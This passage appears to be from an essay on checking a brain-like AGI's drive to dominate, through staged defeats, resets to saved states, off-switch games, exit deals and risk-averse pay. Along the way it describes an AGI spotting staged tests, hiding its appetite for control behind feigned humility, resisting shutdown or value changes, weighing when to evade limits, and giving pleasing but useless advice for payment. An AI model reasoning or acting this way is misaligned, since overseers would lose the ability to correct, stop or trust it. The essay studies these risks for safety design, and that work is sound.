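A defeat also has less effect if the AGI only suspects that the contest is staged. Suppose it is 75 per cent sure that a contest is staged for it to lose, and would expect to win 95 per cent of the time if the contest were real. It then puts its chance of winning at a quarter of 95 per cent, or about 24 per cent. When it loses, the prediction error is −0.24 instead of −0.95, which could explain the weakened losses in the table. To hold the drive at 0.5, the designers would have to make the AGI lose two-thirds of its contests, and every extra staged loss would give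 it another chance to notice the pattern.

An AGI may be able to suspect that a defeat was staged without any clue from the contest itself. Suppose it wins 99 per cent of its real contests and knows that people stage one contest in ten. Out of 1,000 contests, it will lose all 100 staged ones and about nine of the 900 real ones, so when it loses, it should be about 92 per cent sure that someone arranged the loss. The better the AGI is, the more strongly a loss suggests staging, and the less it can learn from being defeated.

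Today's language models can often tell a test from ordinary use, and some have written during a test that they suspected they were being tested. A superhuman AGI would probably be better at this, so a plan that depends on fooling it for years looks weak.

Recognising a staged loss might not remove its effect completely, though. In *Social drives 2*, Byrnes writes that knowing better doesn't *immediately* get rid of unease. In his examples, someone sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside may stay anxious while knowing that the spider can't get out, and someone secretly breaking a norm may feel bad while knowing that nobody will find out. A brain-like AGI might likewise feel a staged defeat for a while, but it would probably feel much less after fifty of them.

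Researchers could look for effects like these in language-model agents by giving one copy of an agent a run of wins and another a run of losses, on tasks whose results the researchers control. They could then ask both copies how likely they are to succeed at a new task, and let them choose between a safe version and a risky one. A third copy would lose as often as the second and then learn that the results were rigged. If its confidence then returned to its starting level, the arranged defeats would have failed as a brake.

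The results might not carry over to a brain-like AGI. Byrnes was still arguing in July 2026 that language models work mainly by imitation. If he is right, a model that sounded less confident after ten losses might only be imitating how people write after losing that often.

### Who could beat it

Real defeats would avoid the problem of the AGI recognizing staged ones, but a superhuman AGI would need opponents good enough to beat it. The obvious candidates are copies of itself, which would never run out. When two equal copies compete and there are no draws, each loses half the time, which in the model keeps the drive at 0.33. When four compete for a single prize, each loses three times in four and the drive falls to 0.14.

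Developers have long used *self-play*, in which a program trains against itself, to make programs better at winning. AlphaZero became superhuman at chess this way. An AGI that trained against its copies might end up with only a modest drive to dominate but be very good at beating everyone else. Losing half the time to an equal would also give it an accurate idea of its own strength, so it would know that no person comes close to matching it.

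Losing to a copy also doesn't teach an AGI to defer to people, and Byrnes's account suggests it might even do the opposite. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, he argues that we most want approval from people whose encounters with us feel high-stakes, for example because they can greatly affect our lives. His nine-year-old craved his parents' admiration but "basically couldn't care less" about impressing a four-year-old who idolised him. In *Social drives 2*, he adds that 13-year-olds copy the norms of 17-year-olds and ignore those of 40-year-olds. An AGI that only its copies could beat might come to care what the copies think, and care as little about impressing people as the nine-year-old did about impressing the four-year-old.

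This is a good argument for letting people win sometimes. A handicap would let them, as when a chess master plays without a queen. But a master who loses that way learns only that he needs his queen, and doesn't come to respect his opponent more. An AGI could also fail without a handicap if it worked on hard problems, since even a superhuman one could presumably find theorems it can't prove. Those failures might make it more careful about mathematics without making it respect mathematicians more.

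A more useful kind of defeat would come from decisions that belong to someone else. In *Social status part 2/2*, a mother gently asks her 30-year-old daughter, Alice, to break up with her girlfriend, and Alice snaps back that she will go out with whoever she likes. The mother loses because it's Alice's life, regardless of which of them is wiser. An AGI could lose arguments like this to ordinary people every day, over what they eat or where they live, however clever it was. The losses would be real, and the AGI would learn from them that being right doesn't always entitle it to decide, which is closer to what its designers want. It might also learn to get its way by persuading people first, so the designers would have to watch how often people changed their minds after talking to it.

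The AGI shouldn't choose its own opponents. Byrnes thinks powerful people surround themselves with flunkies partly because approval feels nice, and that some of the flunkies are ordinary people who badly want an important person to like them. An AGI that also found approval rewarding would have reason to pick opponents who admired it and lost.

### Resentment and concealment

A defeat leaves the loser worse off, and the loser may blame whoever caused it. In a comment on *Social drives 2*, Byrnes imagines two sisters, Alice and Beth, whose parents have to choose one dinner for both. Alice wants pizza and Beth argues for sushi. He suggests that Alice's brain moves Beth some way from "friend" towards "enemy" because Beth is making Alice's evening worse. If Beth moves far enough, Alice will enjoy seeing her suffer and want to pick fights with her. Byrnes says he hasn't worked out the mechanism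 in detail.

If an AGI had the same circuit, regular defeats could lead it to see the people who beat it, or who arranged the defeats, as enemies. In the mild case, it would want a rematch, as some men do after losing. In a worse case, it might stop caring whether its designers approved of it. In Byrnes's account, disapproval normally hurts, but it may not when it comes from someone the agent sees as an enemy. An AGI that resented its designers might therefore lose the motive that had made it follow their norms, which was a better restraint than the defeats.

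If the AGI found out about a secret programme of staged losses, the discovery could have the same effect all at once. The AGI would then have a grievance about being deceived as well as about losing. Telling it in advance would avoid this, but would also make the losses easier for it to discount.

Defeats could also teach the AGI to hide its drive for control. If the designers stage a loss whenever it seems too eager to take charge, it can avoid further losses by wanting less control or by hiding how much it wants, and hiding may be easier to learn. Byrnes makes a similar point about honesty in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*. He thinks an AGI would learn to seem honest before it learned to be honest, because people react at once to how it comes across. Looking humble after a defeat should be just as easy to learn, and a designer who staged fewer defeats whenever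 the AGI looked humble would be rewarding it for looking humble, whether or not it was.

Losses at random times, regardless of the AGI's behaviour, would give it less reason to pretend. The AGI would also learn less from them, since they wouldn't follow anything in particular it had done. And if brain-like algorithms share the weaknesses of brains, enough losses might make it generally listless, as they did the mice that lost interest in sugar water.

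### Leaving the drive out

Regular defeats are a roundabout way to weaken a drive that the designers had to build in. They could instead leave out the part of dominance that enjoys other people's submission, since Byrnes sees basically no use for the "drive to feel feared" in making an AGI safe. He also suggests fixing the friend-or-enemy setting permanently on "friend", which would remove spite and the urge to provoke. He argues that an AGI could still stand up to bullies out of sympathy for their victims.

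On his theory, however, people understand one another's feelings partly by briefly simulating them, and an AGI that lacked a major human emotion might do this badly. It might therefore need a little spite after all, perhaps only during training, unless engineers can solve the problem another way.

Approval Reward is harder to do without. An AGI that wanted only to be admired could be extremely dangerous if it were powerful enough. The pessimist in Byrnes's dialogue imagines it brainwashing people into adoring fans, then altering their brains so that they could adore it more. Regular defeats would do little to prevent that. But Byrnes also thinks the same reward leads people to be sincerely honest and helpful, because they take pride in being a certain kind of person. Weakening the reward is dangerous too, because he believes that sociopaths are people who feel it very weakly or not at all.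 There may be a safe level in between, but nobody knows what it is.

Byrnes would therefore rather influence what the AGI is proud of. It could pick up its pride from people it admires, but he fears that this would give it an ordinary status drive, "happy to lie, cheat, and steal to gain approval". His alternative starts from an innate dislike of being confused, which he thinks grows, in people like himself, into pride in finding out what is true and telling others. An AGI with that kind of pride might not need staged defeats, because losing an argument to someone who was right would leave it less confused. Byrnes calls this his favourite plan because he thinks the others are worse, but he expects it to fail too.

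Even a perfect system of regular defeats would leave an AGI with the tour guide's reason for wanting control. An AGI with no interest in others' admiration or submission would still want other things, such as a cure for a disease, and would get more of them by being in charge. Defeats could reduce this motive only by convincing the AGI, often falsely, that people know better, and false beliefs about its own abilities would make it worse at the work its designers built it for.

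Changing the reward function looks like a better brake than defeats, if anyone can get it to work, because it acts directly on the drive for dominance, whoever the AGI's opponents are. Byrnes describes writing a reward function that produces good social motives as an unsolved problem. Defeats don't avoid that problem, because how an AGI reacts to losing also depends on its reward function.

A few real defeats could still be useful as a test. Before giving an AGI any power, its designers could let it lose something it cared about and see whether it accepted the result, demanded a rematch or began to treat the winner as an enemy. A good reaction would prove little, because the AGI might be acting, but if it reacted badly, they would know to change the reward function and train again, or go back to an earlier saved version, while it was still weak enough for them to do so.

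## Returning a humanlike AGI to an earlier saved state

Designers who can return a humanlike AGI to an earlier version after a bad test could also do so on a schedule, before anything has gone wrong. The reset would remove what the AGI had learned since that version was saved. Nobody can reset a president this way, and a defeat only adds new learning to the old.

### Shulman's fresh copies

Shulman (2010) worked out an early version of the idea in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*. He was writing about emulations, hypothetical software models detailed enough to behave like a human brain.

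The operator saves the state of an emulation whose motives look trustworthy. Every copy made from that file starts with the same motives and loyalties, so he can learn about all of them by testing some. He gives the test copies psychological examinations, puts them in staged situations, and monitors their software as they respond. If they pass, he makes more copies from the same file and puts them to work. After a short time, before experience can change their values, he deletes each one and replaces it with a fresh copy. For a longer job, he can save a second state after the emulation has learned what the job requires, and make his copies from that.

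Shulman expected resetting emulations to be profitable even if nobody worried about loyalty. A company could save an emulation at its most alert and start every short task from that state, which he thought might increase the emulation's output severalfold. Resets might therefore become common for commercial reasons.

The copies would have to consent, because an emulation that cared mainly about its own survival would rather escape than be deleted. Shulman therefore imagined groups of related emulations, which he called superorganisms, whose members would sacrifice themselves for shared aims and agree to be deleted after a limited time. This consent may be an unreliable brake on dominance, because the saved version gives it, and the later version that must be deleted may have changed its mind after a run of wins.

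Shulman also warned about who might use the method. Billions of copies with identical loyalties could staff an army, a civil service and a police force, perhaps with one copy to watch every other resident. They could enforce a democratic constitution or a ban on dangerous weapons, or maintain "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". Presidents such as Compaoré and Muluzi failed to stay on partly because soldiers or party colleagues turned against them. The method would remove this restraint, one of the main ones on a ruler, because every soldier would start each shift as loyal as on the day the ruler approved the file.

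### What a reset removes and what it leaves

Suppose the allies who defeated Napoleon in 1814 could have returned his mind to its state before the Battle of Lodi in 1796. He would have lost the confidence he had gained from nearly two decades of command, along with his grudges and his habit of giving orders to kings. But his old soldiers would still have remembered him, and he could have read about his victories in newspapers.

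A reset rolls back an agent's learned drive and self-estimate. A brain-like AGI reset after a year of running a company would lose the confidence it had gained that year and any resentment of the director who overruled it. It would also lose whatever restraint it had learned from its defeats.

Resetting the AGI would not change its innate reward function. If the designers had given it something like Byrnes's Approval Reward, it would find admiration just as pleasant after the reset as before. In the same job, among the same flatterers, it would probably learn the same habits again. If it were more capable than everyone around it, it would also soon rediscover that and raise its estimate of itself again.

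A flaw already in the saved state would return with every reset and appear in every copy. Testing may miss such flaws. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that testers can't feasibly create every situation an AI might meet, and that situations which unfold over long periods take a lot of resources to simulate. A taste for power that appears only after years in charge would therefore be hard to find.

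A reset also leaves the AGI with most of its opportunity to dominate. It might still have money, contracts, people who are used to obeying it, and copies that nobody has reset. The designers would have to deal with those separately, much as a country has to stop a former president from governing through his successor. Secrets are an exception, because an agent can't use a secret it no longer knows. Shulman suggested that two hostile countries could let each other's emulations in as weapons inspectors if the inspectors regularly returned to a saved state, so that neither country could use what its inspectors had seen to plan an attack.

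### How fast a network relearns

Researchers already reset artificial agents, though they do it to improve learning. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) studied neural networks that learned to control simulated robots or play video games. These networks can rely too heavily on their earliest experience. In one experiment, the researchers let a network collect 100 data points and trained it on them 100,000 times before normal training began. The network had still not recovered after almost a million further steps in the simulation.

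Their remedy was to reset some or all of the network to random values at intervals. They kept the *replay buffer*, a stored record of what the agent had done and what had happened as a result. For the simulated robots, they reset the whole network every 200,000 steps. When they trained the network 32 times for each new step, it recovered its old performance within a few thousand steps and later exceeded it on some tasks. Emptying the buffer as well seriously harmed performance, so the quick recovery depended on the stored record.

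Later work shows that the effect of resets depends heavily on the details. Maheshwari, Raisbeck and da Silva (2025), in *AltNet*, found that performance collapsed after resets when the network trained only once for each new step. They avoided this by alternating two networks. One acted while the other, freshly reset, learned from the first one's experience until it was ready to take over. When they cut the record of past experience from a million steps to 400,000, performance fell noticeably. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, added random errors to simulated robots' sensor readings. On average, resets helped more as the errors grew, but they did not help on the easiest of three tasks, and on one of the harder tasks they stopped helping at the highest error level. The networks' ability to learn declined fastest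 early in training.

These researchers reset their networks to random values, not to a trusted earlier state, and none of them measured dominance. Still, their results suggest a dilemma for resetting an AGI. If the designers keep its records, it can quickly become useful again but may also relearn what made it domineering, while destroying the records also removes much of its competence.

In one experiment, Nikishin and colleagues gave a fresh network the record of an agent that had learned badly, and the new network soon performed well. The old agent's experience had been good enough to learn from, and the problem was what early training had done to its network. If an AGI becomes domineering because it happened to win its first fifty contests, a fresh copy might read the same history and draw better conclusions. But if taking control reliably brings reward, the fresh copy will find that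 in the record too.

### Drift in long conversations

Opening a new chat with a language model is a more familiar kind of reset. The model's trained network normally stays the same during a conversation, so a new chat removes whatever effect the old one had on its behaviour. Researchers call a gradual departure from the model's usual or assigned character *persona drift*. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites an experiment in which an older model, LLaMA-2-70B, drifted within eight rounds of talking to itself. According to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), one proposed cause is that the original instruction has less influence as the conversation grows.

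Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, found a direction in the internal activity of three models that tracks how close each one is to its default character as a helpful assistant. The models stayed near that character during coding and other practical tasks, but drifted from it in conversations with emotionally vulnerable users or about the model's own nature. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, a model drifted far enough to encourage suicidal thoughts.

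Coding may be less safe than that suggests. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real coding sessions, some thousands of steps long. They copied one session at several points and asked 23 models questions such as which programming language they liked best, then compared the answers with those given after meaningless filler of the same length. In 17 of the 23 models, the usual assistant manner weakened by at least 0.3 points on a 0-to-3 scale. A model that would normally say it had no preferences might now choose Python.

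The shift away from the assistant manner often appeared by the first point the researchers measured, instead of building up steadily. If dominance appeared that early, even frequent resets might come too late. When a coding session gets too long, the software usually replaces the older part with a summary, but this did not reliably restore the assistant manner. A single short scripted exchange that reminded the model of its role and showed it how to answer restored it in nearly every model tested. But control exchanges suggested that the effect was a general change of style, so the reminder itself may not have mattered much.

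Drift can move a model towards what its developers intended as well as away from it. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), models told to be sarcastic became less hostile over a conversation and models told to be cold became warmer, both moving back towards their trained defaults.

None of these studies shows a model becoming more eager for power because it has succeeded. A preference for Python isn't a desire for power, and Ding and colleagues say they measured a manner of responding and do not assume a lasting self behind it. A brain-like AGI would also keep learning as it worked, so starting a new conversation would not undo the changes, and its designers would have to restore the saved network.

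Lu and colleagues' remedy may be more useful than their measurements of drift. They kept a model's activity within its normal range along the assistant direction, which reduced harmful responses without making the model less capable or erasing the conversation. Nobody has shown that a brain-like AGI would have a similar direction for the dominance drive, but if researchers could find one, they could limit the drive directly without altering the AGI's memories.

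### How often to reset

Finnveden and colleagues begin with reasons people's goals change, such as hunger, ageing, social pressure and new arguments. Designers could perhaps spare an AGI some of these, but it would still have to learn facts and adjust its habits to new problems. If its goals were mixed in with its other knowledge, as human goals seem to be, that learning might change them. A goal could also shift if the concepts in it changed meaning. For example, an AGI told to protect the company might slowly come to count itself as the company.

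They think it would be easy to return a digital mind to an earlier state as often as its owners liked, but that constant resets would stop it from acting competently. Suppose, as an illustration, that an AGI needs one day after each reset to learn the background to its job. Its dominance drive starts at 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, and each day it moves 5 per cent of the remaining distance towards 1.

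| Days between resets | Time spent relearning the job | Drive just before the reset |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.19 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.46 |
| 30 | 3% | 0.81 |

Shulman's second saved state would help. If the designers save the AGI at the end of its first day and start every copy from there, they lose no more time to relearning, and the drive is still only about 0.23 after two days' work. But no copy ever knows more about the job than the first one knew after a day. If they save a new state after every stint to keep what the AGI has learned, they also save the extra drive, which reaches 0.81 after 30 days, the same as with no resets.

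The economist Robin Hanson made a related objection in *Shulman On Superorgs* (2011). Copies that adapt to different tasks may be hard to merge into one mind with all their skills. An organisation that relied on brief copies of a single version would therefore innovate less, and that version might do each task much worse than a specialist. Hanson also doubted that anyone could easily separate a large mind's values from the rest of it. If he is right, designers could not easily restore a mind's old values while keeping its new skills.

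Finnveden and colleagues would let some systems keep their memories but give them less power. A researcher AGI might think about a problem for months, while copies that had spent much less time on it had to approve each new design. These copies might not understand everything they approved, but they could still block a catastrophe. This resembles a term limit because the agents with the longest experience would have the least authority. It would reduce their opportunity to dominate without erasing their memories.

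Another suggestion is to have many copies with slightly different histories vote on a decision. Voting would cancel out random drift but do little about drift caused by success. If winning makes every copy keener on control, the majority will be too.

Resets would also erase improvements. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that their methods would block changes that come from reflection, which many people would want to allow. For example, if an AGI had come to see its owner's cause as unjust, a reset would restore its earlier belief in that cause.

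### Whether a reset would wrong the agent

If a humanlike AGI had experiences and interests, resetting it might be a serious wrong. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, make the case with a story about Emma, a conscious emulation owned by a fictional company. The company stages situations to see what she would do if her interests conflicted with humanity's. When she chooses badly, it erases her memory, adjusts her and tests her again. It also erases her memory regularly when she behaves well, so that she has no chance to plot. For office work, it returns her to a state in which she believes she has just woken from a nap after a pleasant holiday.

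Destruction is the most obvious of the wrongs they identify. They allow that a person might survive some memory erasure, but the company also deletes whole copies of Emma. It's not clear whether a reset would count as memory erasure or destruction. An operator who overwrites a running mind with an older file could say that the AGI has forgotten a month, or that one AGI has ended and another has started.

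Shulman noted that returning an emulation to an earlier saved state is less troubling on some views of personal identity. The philosopher Derek Parfit held that what matters in survival is psychological connection and continuity, such as overlapping memories and intentions. On such a view, replacing an emulation with a copy made the night before might be no worse than waking up after a night out and remembering none of it. In a 2009 survey that Shulman cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an exact copy elsewhere, while slightly fewer thought that the person dies.

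The comparison with a forgotten night is weaker than it looks, however. The philosophers were considering a copy that carries on from the moment of destruction, with every memory intact. After a reset, the new copy carries on from an earlier moment, and nobody carries on from the later one. The difference is small if only an hour has passed, but after ten years the AGI may have formed friendships and changed its mind about most things. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) argues that gradual drift in a language model's character can be compatible with psychological continuity, as when a child grows into a very different adult. By that reasoning, an AGI that had slowly become domineering would still be the same individual, and its designers could not justify the reset by saying that an impostor had replaced it.

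Resetting an agent more often makes each loss smaller, but an agent returned to the same saved state every day for ten years still loses the ten years and never gets to build on anything it has done. This comes close to what Bradley and Saad call wrongful stunting. If the purpose is to remove beliefs the agent's owners dislike, they would also call it brainwashing.

The designers might reply that they are defending themselves. Bradley and Saad answer that the company created the danger and that Emma poses no immediate threat, so destroying her is like assassinating innocent scientists because they could one day misuse their abilities. This objection is stronger against routine resets than against emergency ones. If an AGI had begun to seize power and its designers had no milder way to stop it, self-defence would be a much better excuse, though they would still be responsible for building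 it.

Whoever resets the AGI might also try to compensate it with a pleasant life between resets. Bradley and Saad doubt that this cancels the wrong, and quote the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's remark that having once supported a colleague's pay rise doesn't entitle anyone to punch her in the nose. A pleasant life for one copy also can't compensate another copy that no longer exists.

An AGI's consent might help justify returning it to an earlier saved state. Hanson suggested that copies could agree to the terms of their lives before anyone created them, and Shulman compared a willing emulation to a soldier prepared to die for her country. But Shulman also expected operators to strengthen that willingness through training, and Bradley and Saad object to consent that depends on earlier deception and brainwashing. Consent would be a stronger justification if the AGI could refuse and its designers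 would accept the refusal.

Designers could store the later state when they restore the earlier one, so that nothing is destroyed. That version of the AGI would then be closer to asleep than dead, and they could wake it if they found a safe way to do so. But it would also be the most domineering version, and someone could steal the stored copy or start it again.

Finnveden and colleagues accept that frequent resets would raise severe ethical problems for human minds, but add that it may be possible to design an AGI with a very different mind that resets would not harm. A brain-like AGI would be a poor candidate, because the more humanlike its motives were, the more likely it would be to mind losing its past.

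## Whether a capable agent would accept such limits

An AGI that minded losing its past would have a reason to prevent a reset. Even one with no feelings about its past and no desire for rank might prevent a reset that would stop it from finishing something it cared about.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) traces this idea to Steve Omohundro, who argued in 2008 that self-preservation helps with most goals. A robot may not care whether it exists, but it still has a reason to keep running because, as Stuart Russell, one of the paper's authors, puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar case for acquiring resources, and the same reasoning applies to an agent's values. If an AGI wants to cure a disease and its designers plan to change that goal, it can expect fewer people to be cured afterwards,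 so it has a reason to keep the goal it has.

Such an agent would have a reason to avoid nearly every brake on dominance. Term limits and rotation take away its resources, and a reset takes away its knowledge and perhaps its values. Even a defeat, if it works as intended, changes the agent.

The argument applies to agents with lasting goals. An AGI that cared only about answering today's question well would lose little by stepping down tomorrow, but it might be less useful. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes expects that an AGI that cares too much about the future would escape control and act on its own, and that one that cares too little would neglect what's important. He tentatively thinks there is a safe level in between, because some people seem to have found it.

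Some AI models from 2025 and 2026 acted against limits their developers had set, though it is often unclear whether they were protecting a lasting goal.

### When doubt gives an agent a reason to stop

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues looked for conditions in which a robot would have an incentive to leave its off switch working. In their game, the robot can carry out its plan at once without consulting the human, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot's goal is to do what is good for the human, but it isn't sure what that is.

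Suppose a good plan is worth 10 to the human, a bad one is worth −20, and switching the robot off is worth 0. If the robot is 80 per cent sure that its plan is good, acting at once is worth 8 − 4 = 4 on average. If it waits and she always chooses correctly, she switches it off whenever the plan is bad, and the average rises to 8. The robot therefore gains by letting her decide, even though it thinks she will probably say yes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this holds whenever the human is perfectly rational and the robot thinks its plan could be either good or bad.

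The robot has less reason to wait as it becomes more confident in its own judgment. The last column of the table shows how often the human can choose wrongly before the robot does better by ignoring her.

| Robot's confidence in its plan | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting, if she never errs | Error rate at which waiting stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 10% |
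| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

At 80 per cent confidence, the robot should still consult someone who is wrong a quarter of the time. At 99 per cent, it should ignore anyone who is wrong more than about once in fifty decisions. Ignoring the person is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not give the toddler an off switch.

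In the game, the robot's restraint therefore depends on its estimate of itself. An AGI with a long record of good plans would have grounds to raise that estimate, even without a humanlike thrill of winning, and would then have less reason to let people stop it.

Designers could try to keep the AGI permanently unsure of what people want. But a robot that is less confident than the evidence warrants makes worse choices, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the loss grows as the robot has more actions to choose from. They also note that the robot in their game can learn what the human wants only from her decision about the switch. An AGI with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what people want and then decide for itself.

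*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms that, when the human reasons imperfectly, an AI will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that this uncertainty may not be enough, because an AI might not value learning, or might doubt that deferring to people would teach it their actual preferences.

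The original game also assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In one of its examples, a woman wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs the old or new version of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the deletion code fits. All four combinations are equally likely. Code that fits has a payoff of 3 on the old system and 5 on the new one. New code on the old system crashes the computer, for a payoff of −5, while old code on the new system merely fails, for a payoff of −1.

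If the assistant always asks first, the best the user can do is say yes whenever she has the new system, for an average payoff of 1. If it runs old code without asking and consults her only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. So the best possible assistant sometimes acts without asking her, even though she is perfectly rational and they both want the same thing.

Giving people more information doesn't reliably solve this. Garber and colleagues found cases in which a better-informed human makes the AI defer less. They also proved that an AI that knows everything the human knows never needs to defer. A superhuman AGI might come close to knowing that much on most questions.

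All these games assume the AI wants what is good for the human. An AGI with a drive to dominate would also want something for itself, so it could be quite sure that people wanted it to step down and still not want to.

### Making it worthwhile to leave

Suppose, for illustration, that an agent is due to give up power. It values successful evasion at 100, failed evasion at 0, leaving for good at 20, and leaving with a prospect of return at 50. A risk-neutral agent, which cares only about the average result, evades if its chance of success is above 20 per cent when it would otherwise leave for good, or above 50 per cent when it would have a prospect of return.

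A more cautious agent might value each result at the square root of its payoff. Success would then be worth 10 and a permanent exit about 4.5, so the agent would evade the limit only if its chance of success were above 45 per cent.

| Chance of success above which the agent evades | Permanent exit (20) | Exit with a prospect of return (50) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 20% | 50% |
| Square-root utility | 45% | 71% |

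Given a two-in-three chance of evading the limit, roughly the success rate of presidents who tried to outstay their terms, the cautious agent would leave if it could hope to return. Given a 95 per cent chance, it would try to evade the limit in all four cases, and a capable AGI might well have a chance that good.

The designers could offer the agent a better exit. But for a risk-neutral agent with a 95 per cent chance of success to accept the limit, the exit would have to be worth more than 95, and even the square-root agent would want just over 90. The designers would have to give it almost everything it could have seized. A secure exit would give the agent a reason to leave, but wouldn't weaken its drive or lower its estimate of itself.

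The AI company Anthropic has made a modest offer of this kind to its language models. In November 2025 it promised to preserve the weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) of every model it releases publicly, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview models before retiring them and record any preferences they have about future models, though it did not commit to acting on them. Its reasons included safety and the possibility that the models' welfare matters.

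A model that mainly feared permanent deletion might find this reassuring, because someone could run it again from storage. In the illustration, that could move its exit from 20 towards 50. But storage offers little to an agent that wants to finish its work or rule people, since it can do neither while stored. The promise also depends on the company surviving and keeping its word. Still, it is an easy promise to make, and it may matter most for humanlike agents that would mind deletion, including those that had once consented to it.

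### Paying a very cautious agent

In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), the philosophers William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley propose training AIs to value each extra dollar or unit of computing power less than the one before, so that they have less to gain from winning. People would then pay these AIs to cooperate, including any that turned out to have goals their developers never intended.

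Their example agent values a wealth of *w* dollars at 1 − e^(−0.01*w*). This value rises quickly at first but never reaches 1, so a thousand dollars is worth almost as much to the agent as the whole universe. Suppose the agent thinks a rebellion has a 50 per cent chance of success, and is 51 per cent sure that people would keep a promise to pay it. A promise of about $394, or around ten cents a day, is then enough to make it cooperate. A risk-neutral agent with the same chance of success would want more than half the universe.

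This agent is far more cautious than the one with square-root utility, and it might cooperate even if rebellion had a 95 per cent chance of success. About $457 would be enough if it were 96 per cent sure of being paid, but no sum would be enough if it were only 94 per cent sure. The size of the offer matters much less than whether the agent thinks people are more likely to pay than its rebellion is to succeed.

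MacAskill and Thornley accept that their proposal would fail with an AGI that was nearly certain of winning. They would make deals earlier, paying weaker AIs to reveal their real goals or help with safety research. Such an AI would also have to consider that any apparent chance to rebel might be a test. This suspicion would make a staged defeat less effective, but here it helps by lowering the AI's estimate of its chances of winning.

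Repeated success could undo the deal if each victory raised the example agent's estimate of its chances of winning, as may happen in animals after they win a fight. That estimate could eventually exceed the agent's trust in the people paying it. Getting richer would not make the agent bolder, because its attitude to a given gamble doesn't depend on how much it already has.

That trust may be hard to earn. Developers control almost everything an AI sees, and people are likely to make it false offers, in tests and otherwise. MacAskill and Thornley suggest actually paying AIs from the start, building a long record of doing so, and perhaps creating a charitable trust with a legal duty to meet AIs' reasonable requests.

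Designers would also have to get the level of caution right. An AI that was too cautious might steal $10 when it was almost sure to get away with it, rather than work for a larger but less certain wage. A risk-averse AI that cared only about human welfare might also try to wipe out humanity to rule out an even worse fate, so MacAskill and Thornley advise against giving such an AI that goal.

Researchers would train this caution by letting AIs choose between small gambles for real money and rewarding choices that fit the intended pattern. They could train on prizes below $1,000 and test on prizes up to $100,000. Early experiments with language models suggest that caution learned at low stakes carries over substantially, though imperfectly, to enormous ones. But the enormous stakes were presumably hypothetical, and nobody can safely train an AI on a real opportunity to take over the world.

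A reader of Forethought's newsletter asked whether making an AI cautious would remove the warning signs, since a cautious AI would rebel only when nobody could stop it. The reply was that an AI that accepted payment to reveal its bad intentions would give a similar warning without doing any damage. That works only if the AI accepts the offer before it becomes strong enough to refuse.

Byrnes objects that an AI which cares a lot about being paid may tell people what they want to hear. In the comments on *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he imagines a company asking its risk-averse superintelligence how to stop another company's AI from destroying everyone. It has three options:

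- It can rebel, with a 50 per cent chance of success.
- It can offer a pleasant plan that won't work, collect $500 for certain and enjoy the money until the disaster.
- It can offer an honest plan that people may reject, in which case it gets nothing and the disaster follows.

If people accept the honest plan 80 per cent of the time, MacAskill and Thornley's example agent, counting only the money, would value rebellion at about 0.50, the pleasant plan at 0.99 and the honest plan at 0.79, so it would choose the pleasant plan. Its eagerness for a safe $500 stops it from rebelling but also leads it to give bad advice. If the agent also cared enough about the disaster to reject the pleasant plan, the honest plan could beat rebellion only if people accepted it more than half the time.

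MacAskill and Thornley would deal with bad advice partly by auditing some of the work and delaying payment until people could judge it. Byrnes replies that delay doesn't help if the first proof of bad advice is everyone's death. This objection is strong in such cases but much weaker for ordinary tasks, where people survive a bad plan and can refuse to pay for it.

Byrnes also argues that payment gives people influence only over an AI they already control. An AI that runs its own businesses has no special reason to want $500 from its designers. A wage, like a secure exit, works best before the agent has much opportunity to act alone.

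### An agent that doesn't mind when it ends

Thornley has also worked on making an agent stop caring how long it runs. In *The shutdown problem* (2024), he says such an agent should shut down when someone presses a button, not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise do its job well. He proves three theorems suggesting that agents which meet some innocent-looking conditions will often interfere with the button, even when they have to give something up to do so.

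An agent might want to cause its own shutdown if it valued shutting down more than carrying on. Making it value the two equally is a fragile solution. Someone who likes tea and coffee equally will take the coffee if it comes with a biscuit, and the agent would interfere with the shutdown button for a similarly small advantage.

Thornley proposes training an agent to have no preference between running for a shorter or longer time, even when one option comes with a small bonus. It would still have preferences between outcomes of the same length. If it is going to run until Friday, it wants to do as much good work as possible by then, but it won't give up anything to keep running until Saturday. In the training method he developed with colleagues, the agent earns less reward if it keeps choosing the same length of run, so it learns to vary the length while working well in each case. The method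 worked in small simulated worlds much simpler than anything an AGI would face.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines this idea of missing preferences with a version of the off-switch game in which the robot can block or cause its own shutdown. One requirement is that the robot's preferences about its work and its preferences about shutdown don't depend on each other.

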